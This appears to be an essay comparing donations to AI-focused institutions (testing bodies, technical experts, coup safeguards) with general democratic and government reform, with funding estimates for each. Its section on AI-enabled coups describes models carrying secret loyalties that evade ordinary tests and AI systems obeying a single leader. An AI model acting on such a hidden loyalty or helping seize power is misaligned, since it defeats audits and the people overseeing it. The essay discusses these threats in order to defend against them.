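Suppose tests detect 80% of dangerous abilities in AI models, and companies or governments act effectively on 10% of the warnings. The world then deals with 8% of those abilities (0.8 × 0.1). Raising detection to 90% would increase this to 9%, while acting effectively on 20% of warnings would increase it to 16%. If tests instead detected 10% and institutions acted on 80% of warnings, improving the tests would be the better investment. Work on either is worth most when the other is already good, so a donor who thinks the testing group is excellent has an extra reason to care how well institutions act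 on its warnings.

This supports better institutions, but not always general ones. A regulator that can't understand test reports needs AI engineers more than it needs civil service reform. 80,000 Hours grants that some of the best improvements may be specific to one problem, such as better forecasting of AI progress. The case for general improvement is stronger when the response depends on other parts of the state. An AI regulator with excellent staff can still fail if the legislature can't pass the law it needs, the courts take years to enforce it, or voters distrust the government too much to accept it.

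### Democratic judgement about risk

Cremer and Kemp give a different reason to improve institutions. They think a small and unrepresentative group has too much say over which risks humanity should take. Existential risk researchers work mostly at a few elite universities and in the San Francisco Bay Area, and rely heavily on very rich donors. Many also hold moral views that most people probably don't share, such as that a future without further technological progress would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Cremer and Kemp believe these views affect practical advice, and they criticise *The Precipice* for recommending research into aligned AI when it could have recommended delaying, stopping or democratically controlling AI development.

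By democracy they mean that a diverse public shares equal power over decisions, which it reaches by deliberating and then combining preferences, for example in a majority vote. They defend this on three grounds:

- Avoiding extinction is a communal project, so anyone who excludes some people's views needs compelling reasons.
- Diverse groups judge better. They cite work by Hong and Page in which a diverse group of problem solvers was more accurate than a less diverse one, even though its members were individually less accurate.
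- Voters are a safeguard against extreme measures, because they would suffer the consequences.

The first is an argument about fairness. It may be right, but it doesn't help a donor who counts only the reduction in risk. The second bears on risk, but its result concerns problem-solving agents in a formal model. A public debate about AI might lack the conditions that make diversity useful in that model. If everyone gets their information about AI from the same few companies, for instance, adding more people won't add many independent judgements.

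The third is the most relevant to AI, because efforts to prevent a catastrophe can themselves be dangerous. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the threat of nuclear war led it to give the President sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments that handle disasters badly may also be more likely to use emergency powers.

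Fear of AI could justify similar measures. Cremer and Kemp discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for stopping people from misusing a technology that could devastate civilisation. The proposal could require everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor. A government with that system could prevent some attacks, but it could also suppress all opposition, and AI would make the monitoring cheap. Courts, elections and a free press would limit this danger whichever technology was used to justify the system. A grant for AI safety policy that ignored these institutions could therefore reduce one AI risk while increasing another.

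Public control also has drawbacks. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people consider citizens far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. A cautious public might delay a dangerous AI model, which may be what the world needs, but it could also delay a useful defence against one. The reforms Cremer and Kemp want differ from the voting campaign in our example. They propose surveys, a more diverse research field, and assemblies in which ordinary citizens deliberate on policies before governments adopt them. A donor could pay for a citizens' assembly on AI without changing how a country elects its legislature.

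### The 80,000 Hours assessment

In a profile from about 2023, 80,000 Hours recommends improving decision-making in governments and other important institutions, which is one large part of general institutional improvement. It considers this work possibly among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but is less confident in it than in other areas.

| Factor | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Importance | Potentially very large: better use of money by governments and foundations, and less risk from conflict and new technologies |
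| Neglectedness | About 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the most promising parts, but many more work on decision making in general |
| Tractability | Moderate: some techniques have evidence behind them, but they may soon reach their limits, and institutions may not adopt them |

The importance rating depends on how powerful the institutions are. A small improvement in how a national security agency reasons could affect war, pandemics and AI. The neglectedness estimate spans a factor of ten, which alone could change which of two similar problems ranks higher.

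Forecasting shows why it is hard to judge how tractable institutional improvement is. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament, and a team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock won. Tetlock and his collaborators identified people with unusually good forecasting records, and found that these people's combined forecasts tended to beat even those of the best individuals. But most of the progress has been on well-defined questions about the near future. Nobody has shown that forecasters can do much better than chance on vaguer questions, or on events more than a few years away. We also know little about the extent to which better forecasts improve large organisations' decisions.

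There is less evidence for other techniques. Training people to judge probabilities seems to work, but mostly in tests with trivia questions. Intelligence analysts use structured methods for checking their assumptions, but researchers have tested few of these against a control group. If prediction markets were as useful as their supporters say, we might expect businesses to have adopted them long ago, because accurate predictions are worth money. That doubt matters less for reforms that nobody can sell, such as making governments take account of future generations.

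80,000 Hours worries most about whether organisations will adopt better procedures. These take time and effort now, may threaten people who benefit from the old ones, and have benefits that are distant or hard to demonstrate. Overcoming those barriers may matter more than inventing better techniques. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who think one problem is especially important work on getting existing techniques adopted, since this is easier to direct at a particular problem than research into new ones. The places it suggests trying include the companies that build transformative technologies and the agencies that regulate them.

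## The case for institutional work focused on AI

The testing group that applied for the donor's $1 million can't make anyone act on its findings, and the other applicant's better voting system might produce a legislature that never takes up AI. Supporters of a third position would spend the money where people make decisions about AI: the boards of companies that build it, the ministries that buy and regulate it, and the offices that advise heads of government.

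80,000 Hours gives company governance as its example of work that both improves decision making and reduces AI risk. A board can delay a dangerous model, but whether it does depends partly on whom the directors answer to. Directors of an ordinary company answer to shareholders, who profit from a release even if other people bear the risk. OpenAI tried to change this by putting its business under the board of a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that general AI benefits all of humanity. Markets are unlikely to produce many such arrangements on their own, because most of the benefit goes to people who own no shares.

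According to the Effective Institutions Project, a group that looks for ways to improve how powerful organisations decide, a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) led to a seat on OpenAI's board for the funder's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky. Helen Toner, who had also worked at the funder, later took his place. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The directors had the formal power to overrule the company's leader, but they couldn't uphold his dismissal when employees and investors could take their work and money elsewhere.

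### Government bodies that test AI models

A government testing body gets access to a model, usually with the developer's agreement, and gives the model tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It then tells the developer and ministers what the model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also develops safeguards, awards research grants and works with other governments.

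One of its recent studies compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. On hacking tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So if a closed model can break into hospital networks, a health ministry may have only about half a year to repair them before a model with the same ability is free to download.

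A private group could do the same study, but it would find it harder to get the prime minister's attention. The institute's directors published their warning in November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute sees "significant limitations" in today's safety techniques and knows of no dependable evidence that these will hold up as AI becomes more powerful, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham called for a deal among the G-20 countries in 2027. This is good evidence that the institute has access to the head of government, but the deal doesn't exist yet.

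The American counterpart is much smaller. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies about $80 million a year for the UK institute, to which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £120 million.

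Private donors can't easily add to those budgets, but they can campaign for larger ones. A House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to put the American centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. His proposal would have added $480 million over the six years. If the donor's $1 million raised the chance of getting the larger sum by one percentage point, the expected gain in authorised funding would be $4.8 million. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year.

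Testing bodies help with some problems besides AI catastrophe. Banks and ministries can use what these bodies learn about hacking, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry. The same British package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, which should also help against natural outbreaks. Neither body will do much for tax policy or the courts, but that doesn't matter to a donor who counts only AI risk.

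### Technical experts in government

An official who receives a test report has to judge whether the tests were hard enough and whether the developer's fix will work. Someone who has trained models can do this in an afternoon, while a generalist may have to rely on the company's judgment. Expert placement brings people with technical experience into government, either by recruiting them directly or by paying for fellowships of a year or so in a legislator's office or an agency. In the United States, TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service run such fellowships.

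Experts can also hold senior posts. Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI, became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the British government's AI Taskforce in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Someone with both jobs can take a technical finding straight to the people writing policy. People from the industry bring knowledge that governments lack, but they may also bring its assumptions.

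Universities could supply experts who have never worked for a developer, if they had enough computing power to train them. The House committee also voted 29 to 0 for a permanent National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers and students. Obernolte told colleagues that without it, advanced research might happen only inside large companies.

Placing experts in government costs little by government standards. At an assumed $200,000 a person, including overheads, the donor's $1 million would pay five experts for a year. The American centre's whole budget would pay fifty if it bought no computers. But the House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, and Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. If the centre reaches the cap, a fellowship that trains more candidates won't increase the number of experts there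 until Congress raises it.

Experts are also useful for turning research into law. In a review of AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens made a quick estimate that efforts to get research adopted receive less than a tenth as much funding as the research itself. The missing work includes drafting clauses that would, for example, require tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. Dickens doesn't worry much about imperfect laws because legislatures can amend them, and he found more historical cases of weak regulation leading to strong regulation than of the reverse. But he reviewed the history only briefly, and amending a law may take longer than building the next AI model.

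An engineer placed in a legislature will spend part of the week on software procurement, chip exports or the security of the power grid. This other work makes the placement more useful to society than a grant for AI tests alone, but it means our donor pays more for each year of AI work. If the engineer spends only half the week on AI, that year costs $400,000 instead of $200,000.

### Safeguards against seizing power with AI

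People who plan a coup have always needed others to help them: soldiers to occupy the capital, officials to carry out decrees, engineers to keep the power on. Any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argue that AI could remove this protection. They describe three dangers, and each calls for a different safeguard:

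| Danger | Safeguard | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and obey one leader | Rules that government and military AI must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Legislatures, defence ministries, developers |
| Someone builds a secret loyalty into a model that others then adopt | Independent audits of models, and security against tampering during training | Developers, testing bodies |
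| A few people have sole use of the most powerful models | Shared access for several agencies and other branches of government, with records of who uses the models for what | Developers, governments |

Some of this work has to be technical because of the second danger. A model with a secret loyalty might pass every ordinary test and behave differently only when whoever it served gave an order, so auditors would have to examine how the developer trained it and who could have interfered. To achieve much, a law against secret loyalties would need auditors able to find them and an army that was not free to ignore the audits.

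Hardly anyone works on safeguards against AI-enabled coups. 80,000 Hours estimates that tens of people work on AI-enabled concentration of power as a whole, which includes these safeguards. The Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* might fund more of this work. It makes grants for model audits and human oversight of advanced AI, among other things, and also supports technology to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. That last aim can conflict with preventing coups, because giving more people access to a powerful model makes a coup harder but makes theft and misuse easier. Giving access to a legislature's own security-cleared staff would be a compromise.

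Dickens sees "no visible path" to solving the problem of AI-enabled coups before AI transforms society, and left it out of the review's recommendations. That doubt is reasonable for the problem as a whole, but it is a weaker objection to single steps. For example, a ministry could add an audit requirement to a defence contract before the rest of the problem is solved.

These safeguards would do little for most other problems, though they would make an ordinary military coup harder once armies depend on AI. Their value to the donor depends on whether they are in place before armies become dependent, because it is much easier to insist on an audit before buying a system than to withdraw the system afterwards.

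### AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation

AI might also help the people who must make decisions about it. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), also published by Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose speeding up particular AI applications so that they are ready before the dangers they could help address. The Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations to guide powerful technologies, ran a fellowship that year for people building tools to improve human reasoning.

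An AI forecasting tool could give a minister probabilities for a hundred possible effects of an AI bill in a day, which would take a panel of skilled human forecasters weeks. Before relying on it, the ministry would want to know how often it is right. Human forecasters can practise on questions that have already been settled, a method called pastcasting. With an AI system, this works only for events later than its training data, which may otherwise contain the answer. Nobody has shown that forecasters are much good at vague questions or distant events, and a faster tool would not solve that problem.

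Fact-checking tools trace a claim to its source and check whether the source supports it. A legislator could use one to compare a company's testimony about a model with the company's own test results. In a negotiation, two governments could each privately tell a system which inspections of their data centres they would accept. The system could propose terms acceptable to both without revealing what else either would have accepted. Both would have to trust that the system was secure and had not been rigged, so they would probably need to inspect it together first.

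A tool that checks claims about AI can check claims about pensions or a war almost as well. This wide usefulness also gives companies a reason to build such tools without help from donors. Investors will pay for better forecasts, but a system that helps rival governments agree on inspections has few customers, so a donation towards one is more likely to make a difference.

The tools could also do harm. The AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how AI models persuade people. A model that is good at explaining why a claim is false may be just as good at making people believe a false one. If most officials came to rely on one company's fact-checker, that company would have unusual influence over the laws that govern it.

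### Choosing which institutions to improve

The Effective Institutions Project makes a more general argument for starting with particular organisations. It sorts existing reformers by what they specialise in. Some know one issue well, such as nuclear security, but officials with broader jobs may see them as representing a narrow interest. Others know one audience, such as one country's policymakers, and have little influence outside it. A third group promotes a product that it thinks would improve any institution, such as prediction markets or a new voting system. These products are often good, but they tend to spread to institutions that want them, which may not be the ones whose decisions matter most. The Project would instead find the most important institutions first and then look for ways to improve each one.

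To find them, it ran a ranking exercise, published in early 2022. Its researchers listed 1,207 institutions, counted how often each appeared among the members of 55 global commissions, and asked 92 experts to name the world's most powerful institutions. Thirty replied. From these results, the researchers shortlisted 77 institutions and profiled 41.

They then estimated what a well-designed $100 million effort to improve each of the 41 institutions might achieve, allowing for how hard the institution would be to influence and for improvements that would have happened anyway. In an invented example, a company's decisions account for one percentage point of existential risk, reform would remove a tenth of that, and other reformers would achieve 40% of the improvement without help. The effort would then reduce existential risk by 0.06 percentage points (1 × 0.1 × 0.6).

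The researchers did this for two goals, human wellbeing over the next ten years and existential risk over the next hundred. Seven institutions came in the top ten for both:

| Top ten for | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Both goals | Amazon, the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President, the US National Security Council |
| Wellbeing only | Google, China's State Council, the World Health Organization |
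| Existential risk only | Alphabet, the European Union, the US Congress |

The researchers put total existential risk over the century at about 8% and estimated that improving all 41 institutions could reduce it by up to 1.2 percentage points. The top ten accounted for more than 70% of that reduction, or about 0.84 points, at a cost of $1 billion. If returns were constant, $1 million would reduce the risk by about one in 120,000. For a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 67,000 or so lives saved, at about $15 each.

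That figure doesn't justify a donation, and the Project itself asks readers not to take its numbers literally. They are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, and they leave out the harm a botched campaign could do. The exercise took 250 to 300 hours, and more than half of the profiles were desk research by people with no special knowledge of the institution. Readers also asked how anyone would influence Amazon or the US President, a question the ranking was not designed to answer.

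The ranking is also dated. The 2022 text describes Anthropic as a new company founded by former OpenAI researchers, and it is now one of the leading developers. A donor who had committed ten years of money to the original list would have missed Anthropic. The ranking is weaker support for any particular list of institutions than for the general idea that a few matter far more than the rest.

The Project's spending has followed the ranking towards AI. It told Founders Pledge, in *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, that most of its resources go to AI governance, which it says has been a core focus since it began in 2021. It commissions reports on how bodies such as the National Security Council could respond to AI risks, introduces safety researchers to people at the major developers, and advises donors. One AI workshop drew funders who planned to distribute hundreds of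 millions of dollars in 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $400,000 over two years for this kind of work, so our donor's $1 million would pay for five years at the same rate. However, much of this work affects institutions only indirectly. For example, a workshop for funders improves an AI company's decisions only if the funders then support work that improves them.

### Testing bodies inside weak governments

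An office that tests AI models depends on the wider government for its money, its leaders and its freedom to publish. The American centre has had trouble with all three. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent agency, has been acting director since then.

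The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because an office can gain influence with the President by giving up the independence that made its advice valuable.

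ABC News contrasts AI oversight with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. AI companies cooperate voluntarily. In September President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration hasn't said how it will check that they do it.

The weaker of the two testing bodies is in the country where most of the leading developers are, which is a problem for the third position. The British institute has more money, but Parliament can't stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States. Better-designed AI institutions could avoid some of these problems. For example, Congress could give the centre's director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results. But supporters of general reform have a point, because those protections would still depend on a legislature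 willing to insist on them and courts willing to enforce them.

Independent testers are also more valuable now that the American centre has stopped publishing, because a private group can continue to publish as long as developers still give it access. A donor who had planned to rely on the centre therefore has a reason to reconsider the testing group.

### What counts as institutional

The other objection is that almost any project can be described as institutional. The Effective Institutions Project's *Refining improving institutional decision-making as a cause area* reports a survey in which 74 people from the effective altruism community judged which of nine broad fields belonged under that heading. The typical respondent put five fields fully in scope, two mostly and two somewhat. Even the field with the least support, which included ethics and research into global priorities, was at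 least somewhat in scope for 62%. A heading this broad doesn't help a donor choose, and redrawing its boundary also changes how neglected the work appears.

Funders can then use the label for things they already wanted to support. The Project's fund supports alignment science and defences against AI-enabled pandemics as well as model audits. These may all be good grants, but research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is ordinary AI safety work, regardless of who funds it.

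The ranking has a similar weakness. The Project took its risk figures from a database whose estimates were generally much higher for AI than for other dangers, and it acknowledges that this is why organisations involved with AI dominated the long-term list. The list therefore isn't independent evidence that AI is the right focus. This matters less to our donor, who has already decided to count only AI risk, than to someone choosing between AI and war.

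A donor can check whether a project is institutional work by asking who would decide differently if it succeeded, and why. For a project that places an expert in a regulator, the answer might be the official who approves or rejects a developer's safety plan, because that official could now tell a good plan from a bad one. A team studying alignment usually can't name such an official, so the donor should compare it with other technical research instead.

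## How much money and labour each area receives

In 2020, when Ord compared broad and targeted spending, he estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing risk from AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism had estimated about $9 million for 2017. A gift of $1 million in 2020 would have increased the field's budget by 2% to 10%. In 2026 the same gift adds about 0.05% to what the main funders expect to give.

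### Donations for AI safety

Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, keeps a public list of AI safety funders. On 1 November 2026 it gave these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
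| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **140** |

Donations should therefore more than triple in a year, but much of the 2026 column is plans and guesses. The OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a list of its AI grants, and its programme also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. Longview has taken down the page announcing its $200 million target. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its work, including animal welfare. Without these three, the total is still $1.3 billion.

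Some money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving made a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and now makes grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Even if every dollar from BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund came from other funders on the list, removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by only $68 million, or less than 4%.

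Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 does not need to be reduced to exclude other risks. Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient Giving's own figure of more than $1 billion excludes its biosecurity grants, which have come to more than $150 million so far this year. The 2025 figure may need to be reduced, because Manifund's $409 million includes a fund with a wider remit, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million. Using the lower number brings the 2025 total down to $508 million.

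Grant commitments also overstate annual spending when they cover several years. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together they total $138 million, or about $58 million a year.

The field also depends heavily on one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. They provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, which accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. If the couple lost interest in AI or lost their fortune, AI safety would quickly become neglected again.

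Manifund's grants database, Trace, suggests that the growth in AI safety funding is recent. It listed $2.8 billion when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August and $3.5 billion by November, with dated grants going back to 2007. The total includes rough estimates where funders publish nothing. Funders' expected giving for 2026 equals more than half the total.

### People working on AI safety

In 2022 about 400 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, 300 of them on technical research. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and related work. These estimates are based largely on the websites of 115 organisations. They omit many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, but include some staff of broad research centres who spend little of their time on catastrophic risk. The technical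 count seems too low, given that 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control alone.

The number of technical staff doubled in three years, whereas donations are set to triple in one. An extra worker adds about 0.09% to a workforce of 1,100, and a donor would have to give about $1.7 million to add the same percentage to 2026 donations. This comparison is crude, because the workforce has grown since 2025 and workers differ far more than dollars do, but it suggests that labour is now more neglected than money.

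Even fewer people work on giving the money away. The funders in the table have about 140 full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety, more than half of them at Coefficient Giving. This figure mostly omits part-time advisers, whom some funders mainly rely on. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve such advisers in 2026, and Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen.

### Safety work inside AI companies

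AI companies, as well as philanthropists, pay for safety research, but we have to estimate the companies' spending from staff numbers and salaries. In 2023 the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost an estimated $32 million, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. This estimate multiplies the size of the teams by typical salaries and doubles the total to cover overheads. By 2025 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 85 technical safety researchers between them, who would cost $51 million a year at $600,000 each.

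Both estimates are probably too low. They allow little for computing, which can cost more than salaries when researchers train and test large models, and outsiders may not recognise everyone who works on safety. Even if the companies spent ten times as much, about $500 million, that would be less than a third of expected donations in 2026.

Companies also support outside researchers. Manifund reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, or $50 million a year at Nvidia's valuation. The data company Mercor has promised $5 million for safety research. A fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, started in 2023 with just over $10 million and appears to be winding down.

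Governments also fund AI safety through testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute has about $80 million a year, and the American centre has $10 million. AI safety gets about $2 billion in 2026 if we add these two budgets to the funders' total, along with $51 million for company researchers and Nvidia's $50 million a year.

### Donations from AI fortunes

People who own shares in AI companies may soon donate much more. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how much of this wealth could reach AI safety. The model starts with the owners' total assets, then narrows them to the portion they can sell, the portion of that they will give away each year, and the share of their giving that will go to AI safety.

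In the main scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly level until 2035. Nearly all of the increase comes from two sources whose assets become easier to sell in 2028. Anthropic's founders give about $3.7 billion a year and the OpenAI Foundation gives about $3.2 billion. The founders have $78 billion in assets and the foundation has $222 billion, but the founders give more because the group is assumed to give away a larger share of its wealth or direct a larger share to AI safety.

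PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario and not a forecast, and the model's starting point is too low. It puts 2025 funding at $0.22 billion, less than half of Manifund's total, and its 2027 figure is less than a quarter of the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026. Measured from $1.85 billion, the rise to $6.84 billion would be less than fourfold instead of nearly seventeenfold. The result is also very sensitive to ownership stakes. If Anthropic's founders held one percentage point more of the company, the model's estimate would rise by about $326 million a year.

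A wider estimate by Nan Ransohoff, cited by PierreChuzeville, puts the new philanthropic assets at about $370 billion and possible giving at $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Most of that could go to other causes, such as medicine or education, but if 5% of the $37 billion reached AI safety, donations to the field would double. Coefficient Giving expects more philanthropic money but says it is unclear how much will arrive or when.

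### Philanthropy for US democracy

The best-known figures for general institutional improvement come from Democracy Fund, a foundation that supports American democracy. Its report *Field in Focus* (Griffin, Lobeck and colleagues, 2023) estimates that foundations gave between $1.9 billion and $2.1 billion a year to democracy work in 2017–18, and between $2.7 billion and $3.4 billion a year in 2021–22. The highest figure is 0.7% of American charitable giving.

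The researchers started with a public database of grants and compared it with the internal records of twelve foundations. The database had missed an average of 20% of those foundations' democracy grants, with a range of 3% to 93%. For the upper estimate, the researchers assumed that the database missed the same share for every funder and that all funders had increased their giving by 61% over four years, as those in their survey had. For the lower estimate, they halved both rates.

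Documented funding came to only $2.9 billion for 2021 and 2022 together, or about $1.45 billion a year, so more than half of the upper estimate is extrapolation. That estimate may be too high, because fewer than half of the surveyed funders responded, and those with growing budgets may have been more likely to respond. But it also leaves out most individual donors, which could make it too low.

Other publications with matching figures mostly repeat this estimate rather than confirm it independently. Bridgespan (2025) quotes the same $2.7 billion to $3.4 billion and credits Democracy Fund. The $3.4 billion figure in *The Power of Freedom Philanthropy* (Reynolds and Salas-Castro, 2026) also comes from Democracy Fund.

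A wider definition gives a much larger total. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Much Is Philanthropy Spending Toward a More Perfect Union?* (2024), foundations and other grantmakers spent $9.7 billion on democracy efforts in 2022. This total includes donor-advised funds, accounts that let people set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later. It also includes projects to bring people together across political divides or give them a sense of belonging. Few of these projects would help a legislature make better decisions about AI.

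Even the narrower definition covers many kinds of work. Of the funders surveyed by Griffin and colleagues, 86% supported voter engagement, 73% election administration and 70% social and racial justice, though these percentages don't measure how much money each received. MacArthur Foundation's *Committing $100 Million to Protect Democracy* likewise lists a $5 million grant for redesigning American governance alongside $1 million for rural organising. A reliable total for changing how a country votes, the goal of the donor's second applicant, is hard to find, and total democracy giving provides only an upper limit.

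Democracy work has far more organisations than AI safety and relies less on any single funder. The Chronicle describes a database of more than 4,000 nonprofits doing democracy work, while the AI safety headcount includes 115 organisations. The largest funder of democracy work, the Ford Foundation, gave $1.2 billion over five years, or $240 million a year, which is a few percent of the total on the same definition.

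Giving may have fallen since these estimates. In a February 2025 survey (Democracy Fund, 2025), only 28% of respondents said the donors they worked with planned to maintain or increase their giving to democracy work. 44% thought the past decade's efforts to improve the health of democracy had been largely unsuccessful.

### Philanthropy for better government

Daniel Stid, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that American foundations gave $14.7 billion to democracy causes over about a decade to 2022. Only $478 million of it (3%), or about $48 million a year, went to the capacity and performance of government. Stid thinks foundations give so little to this work partly because governments have far more money than they do. He argues that this is a mistake, since politicians rarely win votes by spending taxpayers' money on improving their own institutions.

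New funders have begun to fill the gap. The Recoding America Fund aims to spend $120 million over six years on helping state and federal agencies to hire better, simplify their procedures and buy software that works. If it raises the full amount, it will add $20 million a year, or about 40%, to the older yearly figure. But according to FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government efficacy*, the fund had "significant fundraising to do" when it launched. The fund's chief executive, Healy (2026), calls money "the binding constraint" on this kind of work in *Government Reform Needs a Field*. As a fundraiser, Healy has an interest in that conclusion, though Stid's figures support it.

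Tuna and Moskovitz, who provide most of the money for AI safety, also fund general reform. *Open Philanthropy Launches $120 Million Fund To Support YIMBY Reforms*, from their foundation Good Ventures, describes a fund to remove regulations that make it hard to build housing and infrastructure. (YIMBY stands for "yes in my back yard".)

Forecasting research receives so little money that it can be hard to separate from other categories. Of the $34 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted in 2025, about $29 million went to AI, while forecasting shared about $2 million with longevity, fertility, mathematics and several other subjects. Epoch AI's $68 million grant works out at $23 million a year, but it counts as AI-specific funding because Epoch AI studies only AI.

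### Foreign aid for governance

Governments used to spend far more than foundations on democracy abroad. The United States gave roughly $3 billion a year in democracy assistance, according to Reynolds and Salas-Castro, until the Trump administration froze or ended most of it in 2025. *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers 2026) finds that nobody has replaced the lost money. Sweden and the European Commission rescued some local groups, but France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have cut their own democracy aid since early 2025. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, still operates.

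The broader category of "government and civil society" includes aid for public administration and courts as well as elections. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) puts the fall in this aid between 2024 and 2026 at 39.8%, or $8.9 billion, which implies a drop from about $22.4 billion to $13.5 billion. Ukraine received 37.8% of the 2024 total, and falling aid to Ukraine explains much of the decline.

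The real fall in governance aid may be larger than the OECD projects. The OECD projects aid to each sector by assuming that each donor country will divide its total aid as it did in 2024. American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows development policy. But the United States cut democracy programmes by a larger percentage, so the projection probably overstates how much governance aid it still gives.

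Our donor has less reason than a democracy campaigner to care about this gap, because most governance aid goes to countries with no leading AI developers and little influence over what American or Chinese companies build.

### The figures together

| Area | Period | Amount | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2017 | about $9 million | Total spending | Centre for Effective Altruism |
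| AI safety | 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending to reduce AI risk | Ord |
| AI safety | 2025 | $566 million | Donations from listed funders | Manifund, summed |
| AI safety | 2026 | $1.85 billion | Expected donations from listed funders | Manifund, summed |
| AI safety | 2028 | $6.84 billion a year | Scenario for donations from AI wealth | PierreChuzeville |
| Safety teams in AI companies | 2025 | about $51 million | Staff of three companies, without most computing | Estimated team sizes and costs |
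| AI safety workforce | 2025 | about 1,100 people | Staff of 115 organisations | Organisations' websites |
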